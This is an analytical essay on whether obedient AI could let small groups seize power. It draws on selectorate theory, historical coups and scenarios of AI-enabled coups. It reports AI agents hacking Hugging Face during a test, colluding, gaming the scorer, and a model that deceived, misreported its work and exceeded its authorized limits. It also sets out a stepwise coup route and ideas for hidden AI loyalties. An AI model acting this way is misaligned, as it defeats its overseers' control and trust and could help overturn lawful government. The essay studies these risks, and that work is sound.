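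Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung likewise say that alignment might be worth pursuing even if it always made misuse likelier, depending on the size of the two effects. But they deny that alignment always makes misuse likelier. The philosopher Simon Friederich argued in 2023 that a completely aligned AGI by definition tries to do what its operators want, so operators can always misuse it. His conclusion follows only if the machine is aligned with its operators. A machine aligned with everyone whose interests count morally, as Hibbard wanted when he proposed machines that love all humans, would by definition disregard none of them.

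The owner's control also depends on whether the machine's alignment is static or dynamic. A statically aligned machine shares its owner's current goals, while a dynamically aligned one keeps following them as they change. Suppose a president has a machine built to defend the constitution, then decides two years later to stay in office after his term ends. A dynamic machine would help him, while a static one would obstruct him. But the static machine would also obstruct a president who wanted to correct an honest mistake in its instructions, which brings back the original danger if the machine is powerful enough.

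So the trade-off doesn't follow from the idea of alignment itself. Whether it holds in practice depends on the alignment method, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung examine several.

Training a model on ratings of its answers makes it more helpful and more honest, and both qualities make it more useful to someone with bad aims. Developers counter this by also training the model to refuse harmful requests, but a small amount of further training can undo that refusal training. In 2022, Anthropic researchers introduced a version of the method that uses AI ratings, and acknowledged that it also makes it easier to train "pernicious systems". Another method, representation engineering, alters the patterns of activity inside the network that correspond to qualities such as honesty or a tendency to seek power. It can make a model more honest and less power-seeking, or the opposite.

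Some researchers want machines to be corrigible, meaning that people can correct them from outside. Corrigibility is meant to let owners fix mistakes they discover, but whoever holds the controls can also use it to give the machine a new purpose. Robustness research looks more promising because it tries to keep a model's behaviour stable under strange or hostile inputs without making the model easier to redirect. However, a perfectly robust machine would keep bad goals as firmly as good ones.

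Whether a safeguard holds depends as much on the attacker's access to the model as on the method of attack. Anyone who can type to a model can try to trick it into misbehaving. Retraining it requires the company's permission or a copy of the model, and altering its internal activity requires a copy. The owner has all of this access, so a safeguard that reliably stops a customer may not stop the owner.

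Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conclude that some influential alignment methods probably do increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, though they call the question speculative. Their proposed ways of avoiding the trade-off also look less reliable when the owner is the danger, because the person most likely to exploit the trade-off then chooses the method and may not want to avoid it. An AGI with a fixed aim of resisting misuse might protect everyone else, since it would be more capable than the people trying to misuse it. But the owner would have to let his engineers build it that way, and everyone would have to hope that the engineers had got its other aims right.

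Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, objects to alignment work on broader grounds. He thinks the basic danger is the power that superintelligence would give people, including easier ways to make dangerous technologies, and that concentrating on rogue machines has led sceptics to dismiss the whole risk. He also thinks much alignment research brings catastrophic capabilities closer. If so, that research could increase the danger from owners even if it doesn't address whom a machine obeys.

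### The attack on Hugging Face

Neither side can test its argument on a superintelligence, but events in 2026 showed a good deal about how well a leading developer controls its own systems.

In July, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps without a person directing each one. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated at OpenAI's offices with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a safety organisation. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

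Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that within four hours the agents had found a way to cheat on every problem in the test. They then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept the cheats. The Decoder reported in July that, according to OpenAI, the agents broke in to steal the test's solutions. METR later concluded instead that they wanted to learn how the scoring program worked. Any account of their motive needs some caution, because METR found that 7 percent of the transcripts it examined were spoofed.

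On either account, the agents were trying to get a high score. OpenAI used the score only as a measure of how good they were at hacking, much as Westmoreland used the body count as a measure. This supports a modest version of MIRI's third premise, since OpenAI had trained these systems and they still pursued an aim it hadn't intended. The evidence doesn't show that the agents wanted lasting power or meant to free themselves from OpenAI. Hundreds of them never joined the attack, and at least one declined after judging it malicious.

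Agents like those in the incident would be useful to someone planning to seize power, but probably too risky to rely on. Several hundred of them organised an attack lasting days, work that would otherwise take a large team of skilled people, any of whom might reveal the plan. But the agents acted without orders, and their actions brought outside investigators into their owner's offices.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

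On 28 September OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also went beyond its authorized tasks without checking back.

According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had also become less prone to leave a job unfinished, a fault that OpenAI calls laziness. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to keep an agent within its permitted limits while letting it push through obstacles. MIRI's second premise predicts this sort of difficulty, because it holds that the same persistence that makes a machine useful also makes it resist interference.

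Outside tests of an earlier model found similar behaviour. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, put GPT-6 Astra through simulated hacking exercises before its release. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that in 29.2 percent of runs the model completed an attack that nobody had authorised. The figure was 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, which had a smaller set of tests. In some runs GPT-6 Astra carried on after testers told it that anything not on a list was off limits. It sometimes reasoned that an action was outside the limits and then took it anyway, on the grounds that it was harmless or not expressly forbidden.

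The institute ran these tests without OpenAI's usual safeguards, and the model may have behaved differently because it recognised that it was in a simulation. One company's models are also a narrow basis for a general law about capable machines. OpenAI plans to keep the underlying model and use further training to reward the right behaviour, which may fix the fault. MIRI would reply that such training improves only the behaviour that testers can see. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* quotes an earlier OpenAI report that said the industry had not solved alignment well enough to go on "scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

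These failures show that a leading developer can't yet count on its most capable systems to stay within limits. But staying within limits is only one part of obedience, and a lawbreaking owner may care about it less than OpenAI does. The agents overstepped while trying to finish an assigned task. An owner whose task is illegal may welcome a machine that ignores prohibitions to complete it, as long as those prohibitions aren't his own. Deception is a more serious problem for him, because he has to know what his machine has done. Neither incident shows whether these models would put their owner's orders above the law, since nobody at OpenAI had ordered them to break it.

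### How much obedience is enough?

An owner doesn't need perfect obedience to stay in control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them, and adds that someone can lose control at a lower level and keep it at a higher one. If a model running a shop fixes prices without permission, the owner has lost control of how the shop does business but may still be making the money he wanted. If the officers who described Lavender are right, the Israeli army likewise tolerated the program's known errors.

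How much disobedience an owner can tolerate depends on how much harm a mistake would do him. If an agent follows orders on 99 percent of tasks, and each lapse is independent of the others, its chance of completing 100 tasks without a lapse is 0.99 to the 100th power, or about 37 percent. That reliability is good enough for surveillance or propaganda, where the owner can correct a mistake the next day. In a secret plot, a single lapse at the wrong moment could expose the plot. Chin and colleagues also note that people can lose control without any AI gaining it, because AI has disrupted the systems they relied on. A bungled seizure of power could leave a country that neither the owner nor the machine could run.

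An owner might also use weaker, more obedient machines to take power before anyone builds the first superhuman system. A Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book lists what will happen in that period as one of three questions the book leaves open. Static alignment would be enough for the owner's purpose, as long as the machine's goals matched his own until he had won. He could then build stronger machines and lose control of them, in which case the takeover by an owner that some people fear would be followed by the loss of control that MIRI fears.

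For an owner to gain a decisive advantage from the machines, they must become capable enough to provide it well before they become too capable to command. It is uncertain whether they will. If AI improves slowly, the time between the two points could last for years and give several people an opportunity. If AI systems take over the work of improving AI, as MIRI expects, it could be very short. An owner who already commands an army needs the least help from his machines, so he could act earliest.

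The third reply is that even if MIRI is right, an owner may not believe it and may go ahead anyway. Rivals also put pressure on him to act before his machines are ready. Several owners may be able to attempt to seize power, and they will differ in how far they trust their machines. The first to act will often be one who trusts them too much. The prospect of losing control therefore deters cautious owners more than reckless ones, and an owner's attempt to seize power could end with the machine taking over.

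An owner who used the machine to seize power might not notice if he lost control of it. If the machine gave power back to him after the seizure, that would be some evidence that his engineers had aligned it well. But a misaligned machine could also leave him in office for as long as a human ruler was useful, for example in dealing with foreign governments. To tell the difference, he would need people who understood the machine and would report honestly. Most such people would oppose his plan, so he would have good reason to keep them away from the machine.

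## Why does it matter that machines replace people who can refuse?

A ruler without capable machines depends on many people, including soldiers, police officers, tax collectors and clerks. The third step of the claim is that obedient machines would free him from depending on most of them. An owner of such machines would still depend on the few engineers who understand them.

David Hume described this dependence in 1741, writing that a Roman emperor could drive his subjects like beasts but had to lead his guards like men, through their opinions. The emperor could use a second set of guards to control the first, but then he would have to keep the second set on his side. Every chain of command therefore includes some armed people who obey for a reason other than force.

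Employers are in a milder version of the same position. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, a survey of the problem by a careers charity, points out that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs 1.5 million. Anyone who needs that many people has to convince them that the work is at least acceptable. Even those who never strike or resign can work slowly or deliberately lose files. But most of the Manhattan Project's workers did not know they were helping to make a bomb, so they could not object to it.

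### How many supporters does a ruler need?

*Political Competition and Economic Growth* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2001) describes any government by two quantities. The winning coalition, W, is the group whose support the ruler needs. The selectorate, S, is everyone with a chance of joining that group. When Richard I of England died in 1199, the selectorate that chose his successor was 197 barons and the pope. In Saddam Hussein's Iraq, every adult could vote, but the winning coalition was only the Republican Guard and his clan.

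The number of supporters a ruler needs affects how he spends money. Suppose he has £100 million for rewards. If he needs 100 supporters, he can give each £1 million. If he needs a million, he can give each only £100, and he will probably please them more by spending the money on roads, courts and hospitals. Everyone benefits from those, including people whose support he doesn't need. Needing many supporters therefore gives even a selfish ruler a reason to govern well.

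A ruler's supporters are more loyal when they have less chance of a place under his successor. A supporter who defects can help a challenger win and still be left out of the new coalition. *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2008) presents a mathematical model in which his chance of a lasting place is the number of places in the coalition divided by the number of people eligible for them. With 100 places and a million eligible people, the chance is one in 10,000, so he stays loyal even to a bad ruler. In a military junta with ten places and 15 eligible officers, the chance is two in three, so the ruler has to treat his supporters much better.

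If machines did the work of soldiers and officials, W would shrink, and the ruler would have less reason to spend money on the public. But the theory also suggests that his remaining supporters might not be loyal. Suppose he replaces an army with machines that need 20 engineers, and only 30 people have the skill. He has fewer supporters to please, but because W/S is again two in three, each could defect with a good chance of a job under the next ruler. He would avoid this risk only if the machines could also do the engineers' work.

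The evidence for the theory is less exact than its algebra. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith measure coalition size with an index that combines four facts about a government, such as whether it is military and whether parties compete, rather than by counting a ruler's supporters. Other political scientists have criticised the statistical tests. The theory's originators accepted a criticism of how they had handled control variables, but stood by the link between coalition size and public goods.

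### Coups and the fear of backing the loser

Selectorate theory explains why supporters usually stay loyal, but not how they behave during a coup attempt. In *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh studied 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000, about half of which failed. He also drew on 300 hours of interviews with participants, and concluded that a coup is a coordination game, in which each officer's best choice depends on what he expects the others to do.

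Suppose an officer gains 10 by joining a coup that succeeds, loses 90 by joining one that fails, and neither gains nor loses by standing aside. He should join only if he thinks its chance of success is above 90 percent. That chance depends on his fellow officers, who are making the same calculation about him. Plotters therefore try to make victory look certain. They seize a television station and announce that they have already won, because the coup will succeed if enough officers believe them.

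Singh applied this to Turkey's failed 2016 coup in an interview for On the Media's *Breaking News Consumers Handbook Military Coup Edition*. The plotters had a newsreader deliver an anonymous statement, but a general who showed his face would have seemed more confident of winning. They also failed to shut down CNN Türk, and President Erdoğan then appeared on it.

Most of the Ghanaian officers whom Singh interviewed said that their political beliefs had little to do with which side they took. If that is typical, coups are usually stopped by uncertainty, and conscience plays a small part. The historian Danny Orbach disagrees in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (2017). He objects that seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from Ghana, and that Singh left out coups before 1950 in which belief was decisive. In Tokyo in 1936, a rebellion by junior officers was doing fairly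 well until the emperor, whom soldiers thought divine, spoke against it. After that, nobody of importance could support the rebels.

A force of machines could spare a plotter both problems. He wouldn't have to convince the machines that he was going to win, and they might have no emperor. But any human units left in the army would still have to decide whether to fight them.

### Moscow, Seoul and Beijing

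In August 1991 senior Soviet officials detained President Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, held out in its parliament building. According to Orbach's summary of Singh, the plotters were much stronger, but Yeltsin's people persuaded the public and the army that they were feeble old men whose soldiers were deserting in large numbers. Much of what Yeltsin's side said was untrue, but the plotters called off the attack on the parliament at the last moment because they had become almost certain that their troops would disobey. The coup collapsed soon afterwards.

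South Korean officers had to decide whether to obey real orders. On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly, which has the power to end it. Special forces broke windows to get inside. Cho Sung-hyun, a colonel in the command that defends the capital, later testified that his superior ordered him to bring the lawmakers out. He asked his superior to reconsider and told reinforcements not to cross the bridge leading to the Assembly. About two and a half hours after the declaration, the 190 members who had reached the chamber voted unanimously to lift martial law, and Yoon complied before dawn.

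Yoon denied ordering anyone to remove lawmakers, but the Constitutional Court found that he had, and dismissed him in April 2025. The court credited the quick vote to citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly. Few of those soldiers openly disobeyed, but their slowness gave the lawmakers enough time to vote.

In 1989, the Chinese army obeyed orders to clear protesters from Tiananmen Square, although one senior general refused. General Xu Qinxian would not lead his troops, the 38th Group Army, into Beijing. His superiors replaced him, and a court-martial sent him to prison for five years. The 38th went in under other officers on the night of 3 June and did some of the worst killing. Estimates of the dead range from several hundred to several thousand. The leadership had also called in units from several other regions, so it did not depend on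 any one commander. Xu's refusal did not stop the crackdown, because others were willing to take his place.

### Fifty units and fifty copies

A plot that needs every member of a force to obey is more likely to fail if the members decide separately. Suppose a plot needs 50 military units, and each will obey with probability 0.95, whatever the others do. The chance that all 50 obey is 0.95 to the 50th power, or about 0.08. If 50 copies of one AI model control the same weapons instead, each with the same 0.95 probability of obeying, and they either all obey or all refuse, the chance that all 50 obey is 0.95.

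The result of the comparison is different if the plotter can do without some of the units or is looking for only one willing unit.

| What the plotter needs | Chance that each obeys | 50 separate units | 50 copies acting as one |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 50 | 95% | 8% | 95% |
| Any 45 | 95% | 96% | 95% |
| Any one | 5% | 92% | 5% |

With five units to spare, human soldiers are about as dependable as the machines. The last row of the table resembles the situation in Beijing, where leaders needed enough willing officers and could look for them throughout a large army. A plotter whose tanks and drones all run the same model has no such choice. If the model's makers have trained it to refuse an unlawful order, every copy will refuse.

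Neither column is realistic. Human units watch one another, as Singh's account implies, so a few refusals can lead to many more, and a confident start can persuade doubters to go along. That makes human units behave more like copies. Copies of a model can also act differently, because each sees different information. In the attack on Hugging Face, for example, some of OpenAI's agents took part and others did not.

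The owner of a model can also test its obedience in private, an advantage that the table leaves out. Asking 50 colonels whether they would storm parliament would probably end a plot. The owner can ask a model the same question thousands of times, and retrain it if he dislikes the answer. He can't be sure that it will behave the same way when he gives the real order, but he would know far more than the plotters in Moscow did.

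### Workers, taxpayers and oil

Civilian workers, not only soldiers, have some power over employers and governments because they can refuse to work. A strike succeeds when it costs the employer more than a settlement would. If machines can keep most of the business running, a strike costs the employer less and the workers have to settle for less. Even now, refusal may only move the work to another company, as it did when Palantir took over Project Maven from Google.

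Governments need workers because they need taxes. 80,000 Hours argues that this gives them a selfish reason to look after people, since healthy and contented citizens produce more, pay more tax and are less likely to rebel. If a government spends £20 billion on schools and hospitals, and its citizens become more productive and pay £25 billion more in tax, it gains £5 billion. If machines did most of the work, the same spending might bring in only £5 billion, a net loss of £15 billion, and a government that cared only about its budget would close some schools.

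Oil states offer a partial test, because oil brings in a great deal of money with little labour. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith express a government's income as:

income = unearned revenue + (taxpayers × tax rate × output per person)

Output per person rises with public goods such as a free press and freedom of assembly. But these also help people organise against the government, so a ruler who fears revolution wants to restrict them. Restricting them costs him money if he relies on taxes, but much less if he relies on unearned revenue such as oil or foreign aid.

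The authors tested this on about 108 countries between 1972 and 1994. They treated a rise in riots, strikes, demonstrations and similar events as a sign that revolution was becoming more likely. Under such a threat, extra oil or aid revenue worth 10 percent of the economy lowered the authors' index of these public goods by about a fifth of a standard deviation over five years in the countries with the smallest coalitions. It had no significant effect in countries with large coalitions. The index is imperfect, partly because general strikes count as evidence of both free assembly and a threat, but the results were similar with a standard measure of civil liberties.

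Oil seems to make authoritarian governments worse without turning secure democracies into dictatorships. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is one. Some researchers doubt even this limited effect. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and reported in 2011 that growing dependence on oil did not generally make them more authoritarian. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Michael Ross replied in 2014 that the harm appears only after the 1970s, when governments took over oil fields that foreign companies had controlled. If they are right, the harm depends on whether the ruler can get hold of the money. Income from AI would go first to companies, many of them in other countries, so a government would have to be able to tax or seize it to get hold of it.

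When an industry has few workers, those workers can also have great power. In the autumn of 1978, strikes by Iranian oil workers cut output from nearly six million barrels a day to a fraction of that and helped bring down the shah. The technicians who run data centres might have similar power as long as their employers need them.

The comparison with oil may also understate the danger. A ruler with oil can do without taxpayers but still needs soldiers, while AI might let him do without both. Stronger parties can still gain from trading with weaker ones, which offers some reassurance, but it doesn't guarantee that people will earn enough to live on or that anyone will fear their strikes.

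Nobody knows how soon machines could replace most workers. 80,000 Hours cites a survey in which AI researchers gave a 50 percent chance that machines could do all human tasks by 2047, but the same chance that they could do all occupations only by 2116. The two questions mean almost the same thing, so the gap of nearly 70 years suggests the researchers' estimates are not very firm. 80,000 Hours also lists developments that could keep power spread out, such as many companies offering equally good AI, or tools that make government more transparent.

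Speed matters because workers can use their bargaining power to win legal protections only while they still have it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade, while elections and legislation continue at roughly their present pace.

### Facial recognition and protest in China

Governments need the public's co-operation less if they can prevent people from protesting together. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tested whether facial recognition helps China's local governments do this. They collected 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats from an international database of news stories covering 2014 to 2020. They matched these with records of almost three million government purchases, and picked out the contracts between public security agencies and 7,837 Chinese companies that make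 facial-recognition software.

When a prefecture (the level of government below a province) had one standard deviation more unrest than usual, its security agencies bought about 0.2 standard deviations more facial-recognition AI in the next quarter.

Measuring whether the software then reduced unrest was harder. Police buy it where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison might make it look as though the software caused protests. The researchers used the weather to get around this. On a day when people are protesting somewhere in China, local conditions such as thunder or rain affect whether people in a particular town also protest, and police can't control the weather. The researchers used a statistical program to choose the combinations of weather that best predicted unrest, then tested whether good protest weather led to less unrest in places that already had more of the software.

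An increase of one standard deviation in facial-recognition AI reduced the effect of the weather by about a quarter, and a similar increase in both the software and high-resolution cameras reduced it by about half. Cameras alone had no such effect. AI that schools, hospitals and other public bodies had bought didn't either, which suggests that the result doesn't simply reflect richer or better-run local governments.

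These findings support the third step only in part. The main estimate is not very precise, and in two of the four versions it is not statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. Unlike the weather, the purchases were not random, so places with a lot of the software may have differed in ways the tests missed. Beraja and colleagues also say they do not think China's political stability rests mainly on AI.

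The political scientist Xu Xu reported in 2021 that digital surveillance in Chinese counties led to more arrests of activists and less spending on public goods, as one would expect if officials had less need to keep everyone content. In a later working paper on trade, Beraja and his co-authors found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to import Chinese surveillance AI, especially in years of unrest. Those imports coincided with a decline in the quality of the buyers' political institutions, though this doesn't show that the technology caused the decline.

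Surveillance didn't prevent the largest recent show of public disobedience in China. In November 2022, crowds in several cities held up blank sheets of paper to protest Covid lockdowns. The government dropped most of its restrictions within weeks, though the economy and the spread of the virus probably also influenced the decision. Police later used phone data and cameras to track down protesters.

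The study's most direct evidence on replacing people comes from police hiring. A year after a department bought facial-recognition AI, it was hiring significantly fewer officers, and more of its new hires worked at desks rather than on patrol. A patrol officer may recognise a neighbour in a crowd and look away, but an officer at a desk receives a list of names. The department still needs that officer to act on the list and someone to make the arrests.

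## How could a small group use such systems to take power?

If machines could both list the people to arrest and arrest them, a government could enforce its orders with very few people. Whoever commanded the machines could also use them against the government. In an AI-enabled coup, a small group illegitimately seizes state power, relying on AI instead of human supporters.

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar give the most detailed account of how a small group might use AI to take power. They think heads of state, military officials and the chiefs of leading AI companies are the most likely to try, and that it could happen even in an established democracy. They make no claim about how many of these people would want to take power. In the most plausible cases, they think, the person would start by seeking much less power.

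### How many AI workers could a company run?

Davidson and his co-authors, writing in 2025, have in mind AI far more capable than the systems of that year. It would surpass the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, running a government, persuading people and breaking into computers. It would also control robots that could replace soldiers and manual workers. They cite a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run and that mass production could bring this below $1.

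Much of the danger in their account comes from numbers. By 2030, on a forecast they take from the research group Epoch AI, the largest AI company might have computing power equal to 100 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. Each chip can do 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, and the company would get about 40 percent of that in practice. Multiplying the three figures gives 8 × 10²², which they round to 10²³ operations a second. They then assume that an AI worker needs as much computing as a human brain, so that:

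copies = company's operations per second ÷ one brain's operations per second

Estimates of the brain's computing power run from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. The table shows the result for both ends of that range and for a value in the middle.

| One brain's operations per second | Copies the company could run | Equivalent in full-time human workers |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁷ | 1 million | 5 million |
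| 10¹⁵ | 100 million | 500 million |
| 10¹³ | 10 billion | 50 billion |

The last column is about five times larger because a copy can work all 8,760 hours of the year, while an average American works about 1,800. For comparison, the world has the equivalent of about 20 million people working full-time in research and development. Davidson and colleagues think the larger numbers are more plausible, partly because AI researchers would soon find ways to run the copies more cheaply.

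The highest estimate is 10,000 times the lowest, so the calculation is only a rough guide. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* shows how much the method matters. Assuming the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, it puts OpenAI's digital workforce at about 100,000, around 500 times fewer than its main estimate. It also cautions that present systems can't do every human task, however much computing power they have. The table therefore shows how many copies a company could run once it had an AI as capable and efficient as a person, not when or whether anyone will build one.

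### Loyalty and access

Davidson and colleagues argue that three conditions would make a coup easier: machines openly loyal to a leader, machines secretly loyal to someone, and exclusive access to the best AI.

Machines could be made openly loyal to a leader for ordinary reasons. Leaders like staff who do as they are told, and they have legitimate authority over the officials who would buy the machines. A better rule than loyalty to the leader is also hard to write. Suppose a president and a supreme court each claim that the law is on their side. A machine that always obeys the president would help him defy the court, but one that always obeys the court would let the judges take power. A machine that decides for itself may judge badly or act on false information from one side. Armies have so far avoided the problem by building weapons that follow instructions and making human operators responsible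 for obeying the law.

A hidden loyalty is a disposition to favour one person or group that is concealed from users and inspectors. Researchers have made test models with concealed aims, though these have been basic and easy to detect. Davidson and colleagues think it would currently be very difficult to give a prominent system a hidden loyalty without anyone noticing. They expect it to become easier if AI takes over most of the work of building AI, because fewer employees would be around to notice and one disloyal generation of systems might help build the next.

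Inspectors would have better tools by then too. But a company may refuse to show them its training data, and if the company is far ahead of everyone else, it may be the only organisation with the expertise to inspect its own products.

The third condition, exclusive access, could arise if one company first pulled ahead of its competitors and a few people then took control of its systems. The cost of developing a leading model has been growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year, which drives out smaller developers, and a government might merge the remaining ones on security grounds.

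AI that does AI research could widen the gap between competitors much faster. Davidson estimates a 40 percent chance that, in the four months after AI fully takes over that research, better software alone would bring as much progress as three years at recent rates. A competitor four months behind would then trail the leader by about the gap between GPT-2 and ChatGPT.

Many employees at the leading company now use the best models before the public does. If AI did their research for them, the company would have less reason to give them this access, and it could cite security as a respectable reason to remove it. A chief executive or a senior official could insist on keeping his own access.

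These conditions also reinforce one another. A chief executive with AI systems that do research and openly obey him needs no human help to create a hidden loyalty in other systems. A president with exclusive access to a brilliant AI adviser could ask it how to get loyal machines into the army.

### A head of state's route, step by step

The simplest route requires only systems that are openly loyal to the group. Davidson describes it in the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, and he and his co-authors give a similar scenario. Each step requires certain conditions to be in place already, and at each step some people can still stop the takeover.

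1. *The army orders robots.* Tension with a rival power is growing, and the generals are afraid of falling behind. Robots that can fully replace soldiers must exist, and the army must trust them enough to buy them in large numbers. Legislators can refuse the money or attach conditions to it.
2. *The head of state asks for obedience.* He points out that he is commander-in-chief and that drones have never checked the law before following an order. The army has the robots trained to follow both the law and his commands, but nobody specifies which comes first. He must be strong enough to override those who object. Legislators, courts, military lawyers and the supplier can still insist on a clear rule, and they can do it without facing an armed force.
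3. *The army deploys the robots.* Testers must have failed to try unlawful orders, or their superiors must have ignored the results. Commanders can delay, keep human units near the capital, or send the robots back for retraining.
4. *He defies a limit on his power.* A court rules against him, for example, and he carries on regardless. When crowds gather, he orders the robots to clear the streets. The robots must obey, and the remaining human troops must stay out of it. Their officers can still stop him, but they may have to fight.
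5. *He replaces people who refuse.* He dismisses or jails officials who won't co-operate and gives their work to AI. This succeeds only if AI can run the administration and keep the economy going through a strike. By now the main people able to stop him may be foreign governments and whoever maintains the machines.

A head of state who sincerely wants a reliable army could take all of the first three steps without anyone planning a coup, and the steps might be legal. Davidson told AXRP that the US Constitution is clearly meant to limit the president's control over the military, but that he could not be confident its text would forbid an army of robots loyal to the president.

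At the fourth step, the head of state may not need many robots. Davidson thinks a coup could succeed if 10 percent of the machines were loyal to the plotter and the other 90 percent did nothing in a constitutional crisis. This follows from Singh's account, in which most of the army joins whichever side it expects to win. Sixty soldiers were enough to depose the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and ten carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. But a small force can win only if every stronger force stays out, including foreign ones. Davidson and colleagues also cite the 150 soldiers who overthrew President Léon M'Ba of Gabon in the 1960s, but French troops put him back in office within days.

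Speed would also help the head of state take power. In Seoul in 2024, reluctant soldiers gave lawmakers time to vote down martial law, and robots that obeyed at once might not have given them that time.

### Officers and company chiefs

A general could follow the same route if the robots put his orders first. Davidson and colleagues also imagine a military coup in an army that has few robots but relies on AI for advice. Most officers use the same AI system because it is the best. A few officers who are cleared to use the most advanced hacking tools break into it and make it tell everyone that the coup has wide support and is already complete. In Singh's classic example, plotters capture radio stations to spread this message. The plan would fail if enough officers telephoned one another, or if they used several AI advisers that gave different accounts.

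A small group could also seize military robots by hacking them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that a cyberattack on an automated force may give the attacker control of it, not just disable it. The danger is greatest when many machines run the same software and therefore share the same faults.

A chief executive whose company makes military software could take command of the state's weapons if that software had a hidden loyalty to him and passed the army's tests. Alternatively, the company might grow rich enough from AI to build a huge industrial base of factories and robots, then use it to make weapons when the government tries to break the company up. Davidson and colleagues think this is more plausible than a chief executive setting out from the beginning to build a secret army.

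The company's route to power requires more than the head of state's. The company needs a long lead over its competitors, and it must either hide the loyalty built into its systems from every inspection or build factories without raising suspicion. Factories need land, electricity and raw materials, which are difficult to hide.

A company might also gain power over a government without trying to. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study of AI that companies use internally, distinguishes deliberate coups from cases in which a government comes to depend on a company's AI for critical operations. Power may then shift to the company with no identifiable moment of takeover, because a minister who can't run the country's defences without one supplier will find it hard to refuse that supplier anything.

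### Wealth and control of information

80,000 Hours describes two slower ways power could become concentrated, through wealth and through control of what people know. A coup might then be only the last step, or might not be needed.

Workers receive roughly half of the world's income, about $50 trillion a year. If AI could do most of their work, a company with a monopoly on such AI might earn trillions of dollars a year, enough to influence governments or bypass them. It could also buy up scarce minerals or the best sites for power stations before others understood their value. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* raises this possibility for countries too.

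In the extreme case, one country or company would outgrow the rest of the world. Suppose a country already produces 60 percent of the world's output. If its output grows 30 percent a year and everyone else's grows 3 percent, it will produce 99 percent of the world's output after 18 years. If its output grows only 10 percent a year, that will take 64 years. Today no country produces more than a quarter of world output, and no company earns as much as 1 percent of it.

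According to 80,000 Hours, the country would also have to start with more than half of world output, give up some of the gains from trade, and stop its technology from spreading for the whole period. Very rapid growth is essential because few governments could keep such a policy going for 64 years.

Control of information could stop people from noticing a power grab in time. Companies and governments have reasons to keep their best AI secret. Events may also move so fast that only those with the best AI can follow them, while everyone else relies on AI advisers that favour the companies that made them. Grok's searches for Elon Musk's opinions suggest that this bias can arise without anyone ordering it.

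80,000 Hours illustrates the problem with an invented company, Apex AI, whose systems advise a government council. When the president proposes to block Apex's merger with a competitor, the council's economic models predict collapse. Citizens who ask their own AI advisers are told that the merger is in the national interest, and the proposal is quietly dropped.

There is some evidence that AI can persuade people. Davidson recalled an experiment in which AI wrote comments on a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds, and performed close to the top percentile of human commenters. AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, said that the researchers, from the University of Zurich, had broken the forum's rules by letting the AI pose as human, and that he didn't expect the study to be published. Even if the result holds, winning an online argument is much easier than winning over a legislature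 whose members have advisers, parties and opponents. 80,000 Hours considers control of information the least studied of the mechanisms it describes and doubts that it would be enough by itself.

### What could prevent it?

Rival companies are a good defence against a company chief who tries to take power. If several companies have equally good AI, none can build an overwhelming force, and each has the skill to inspect the others' products. Rivals are a much weaker defence against a head of state, because the army could ask every supplier to build systems that put his orders first. A supplier that refused might only lose the contract. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, its three competitors signed.

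Rival states could make it harder for a new regime to hold power by refusing to deal with it or by sending troops, as France did in Gabon. But fear of those rivals is also the most likely reason for an army to buy robots before anyone has settled whom they obey, which makes a takeover easier to begin.

Wide access to AI might let a plotter's opponents use it against him. Capable models tend to spread, because the computing needed to train a model to a given standard has been falling by a factor of three each year. A model that takes $1 billion of computing to train today would take about $111 million in two years. At this rate, poorer developers can often catch up within a year or two. More than twenty groups have trained models near the frontier since 2020, compared with four in the two decades before.

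A delay of one or two years in wider access to AI may not matter much while AI improves at its recent pace. It would matter much more if AI systems doing research could make three years' progress in four months. The danger of exclusive access therefore depends largely on how much AI speeds up its own development, and 80,000 Hours accepts that this effect may be weak. Even if it is, ordinary citizens with excellent AI on their phones could not stop a robot that obeyed the president. Wide access therefore protects people better against propaganda and legal trickery than against force.

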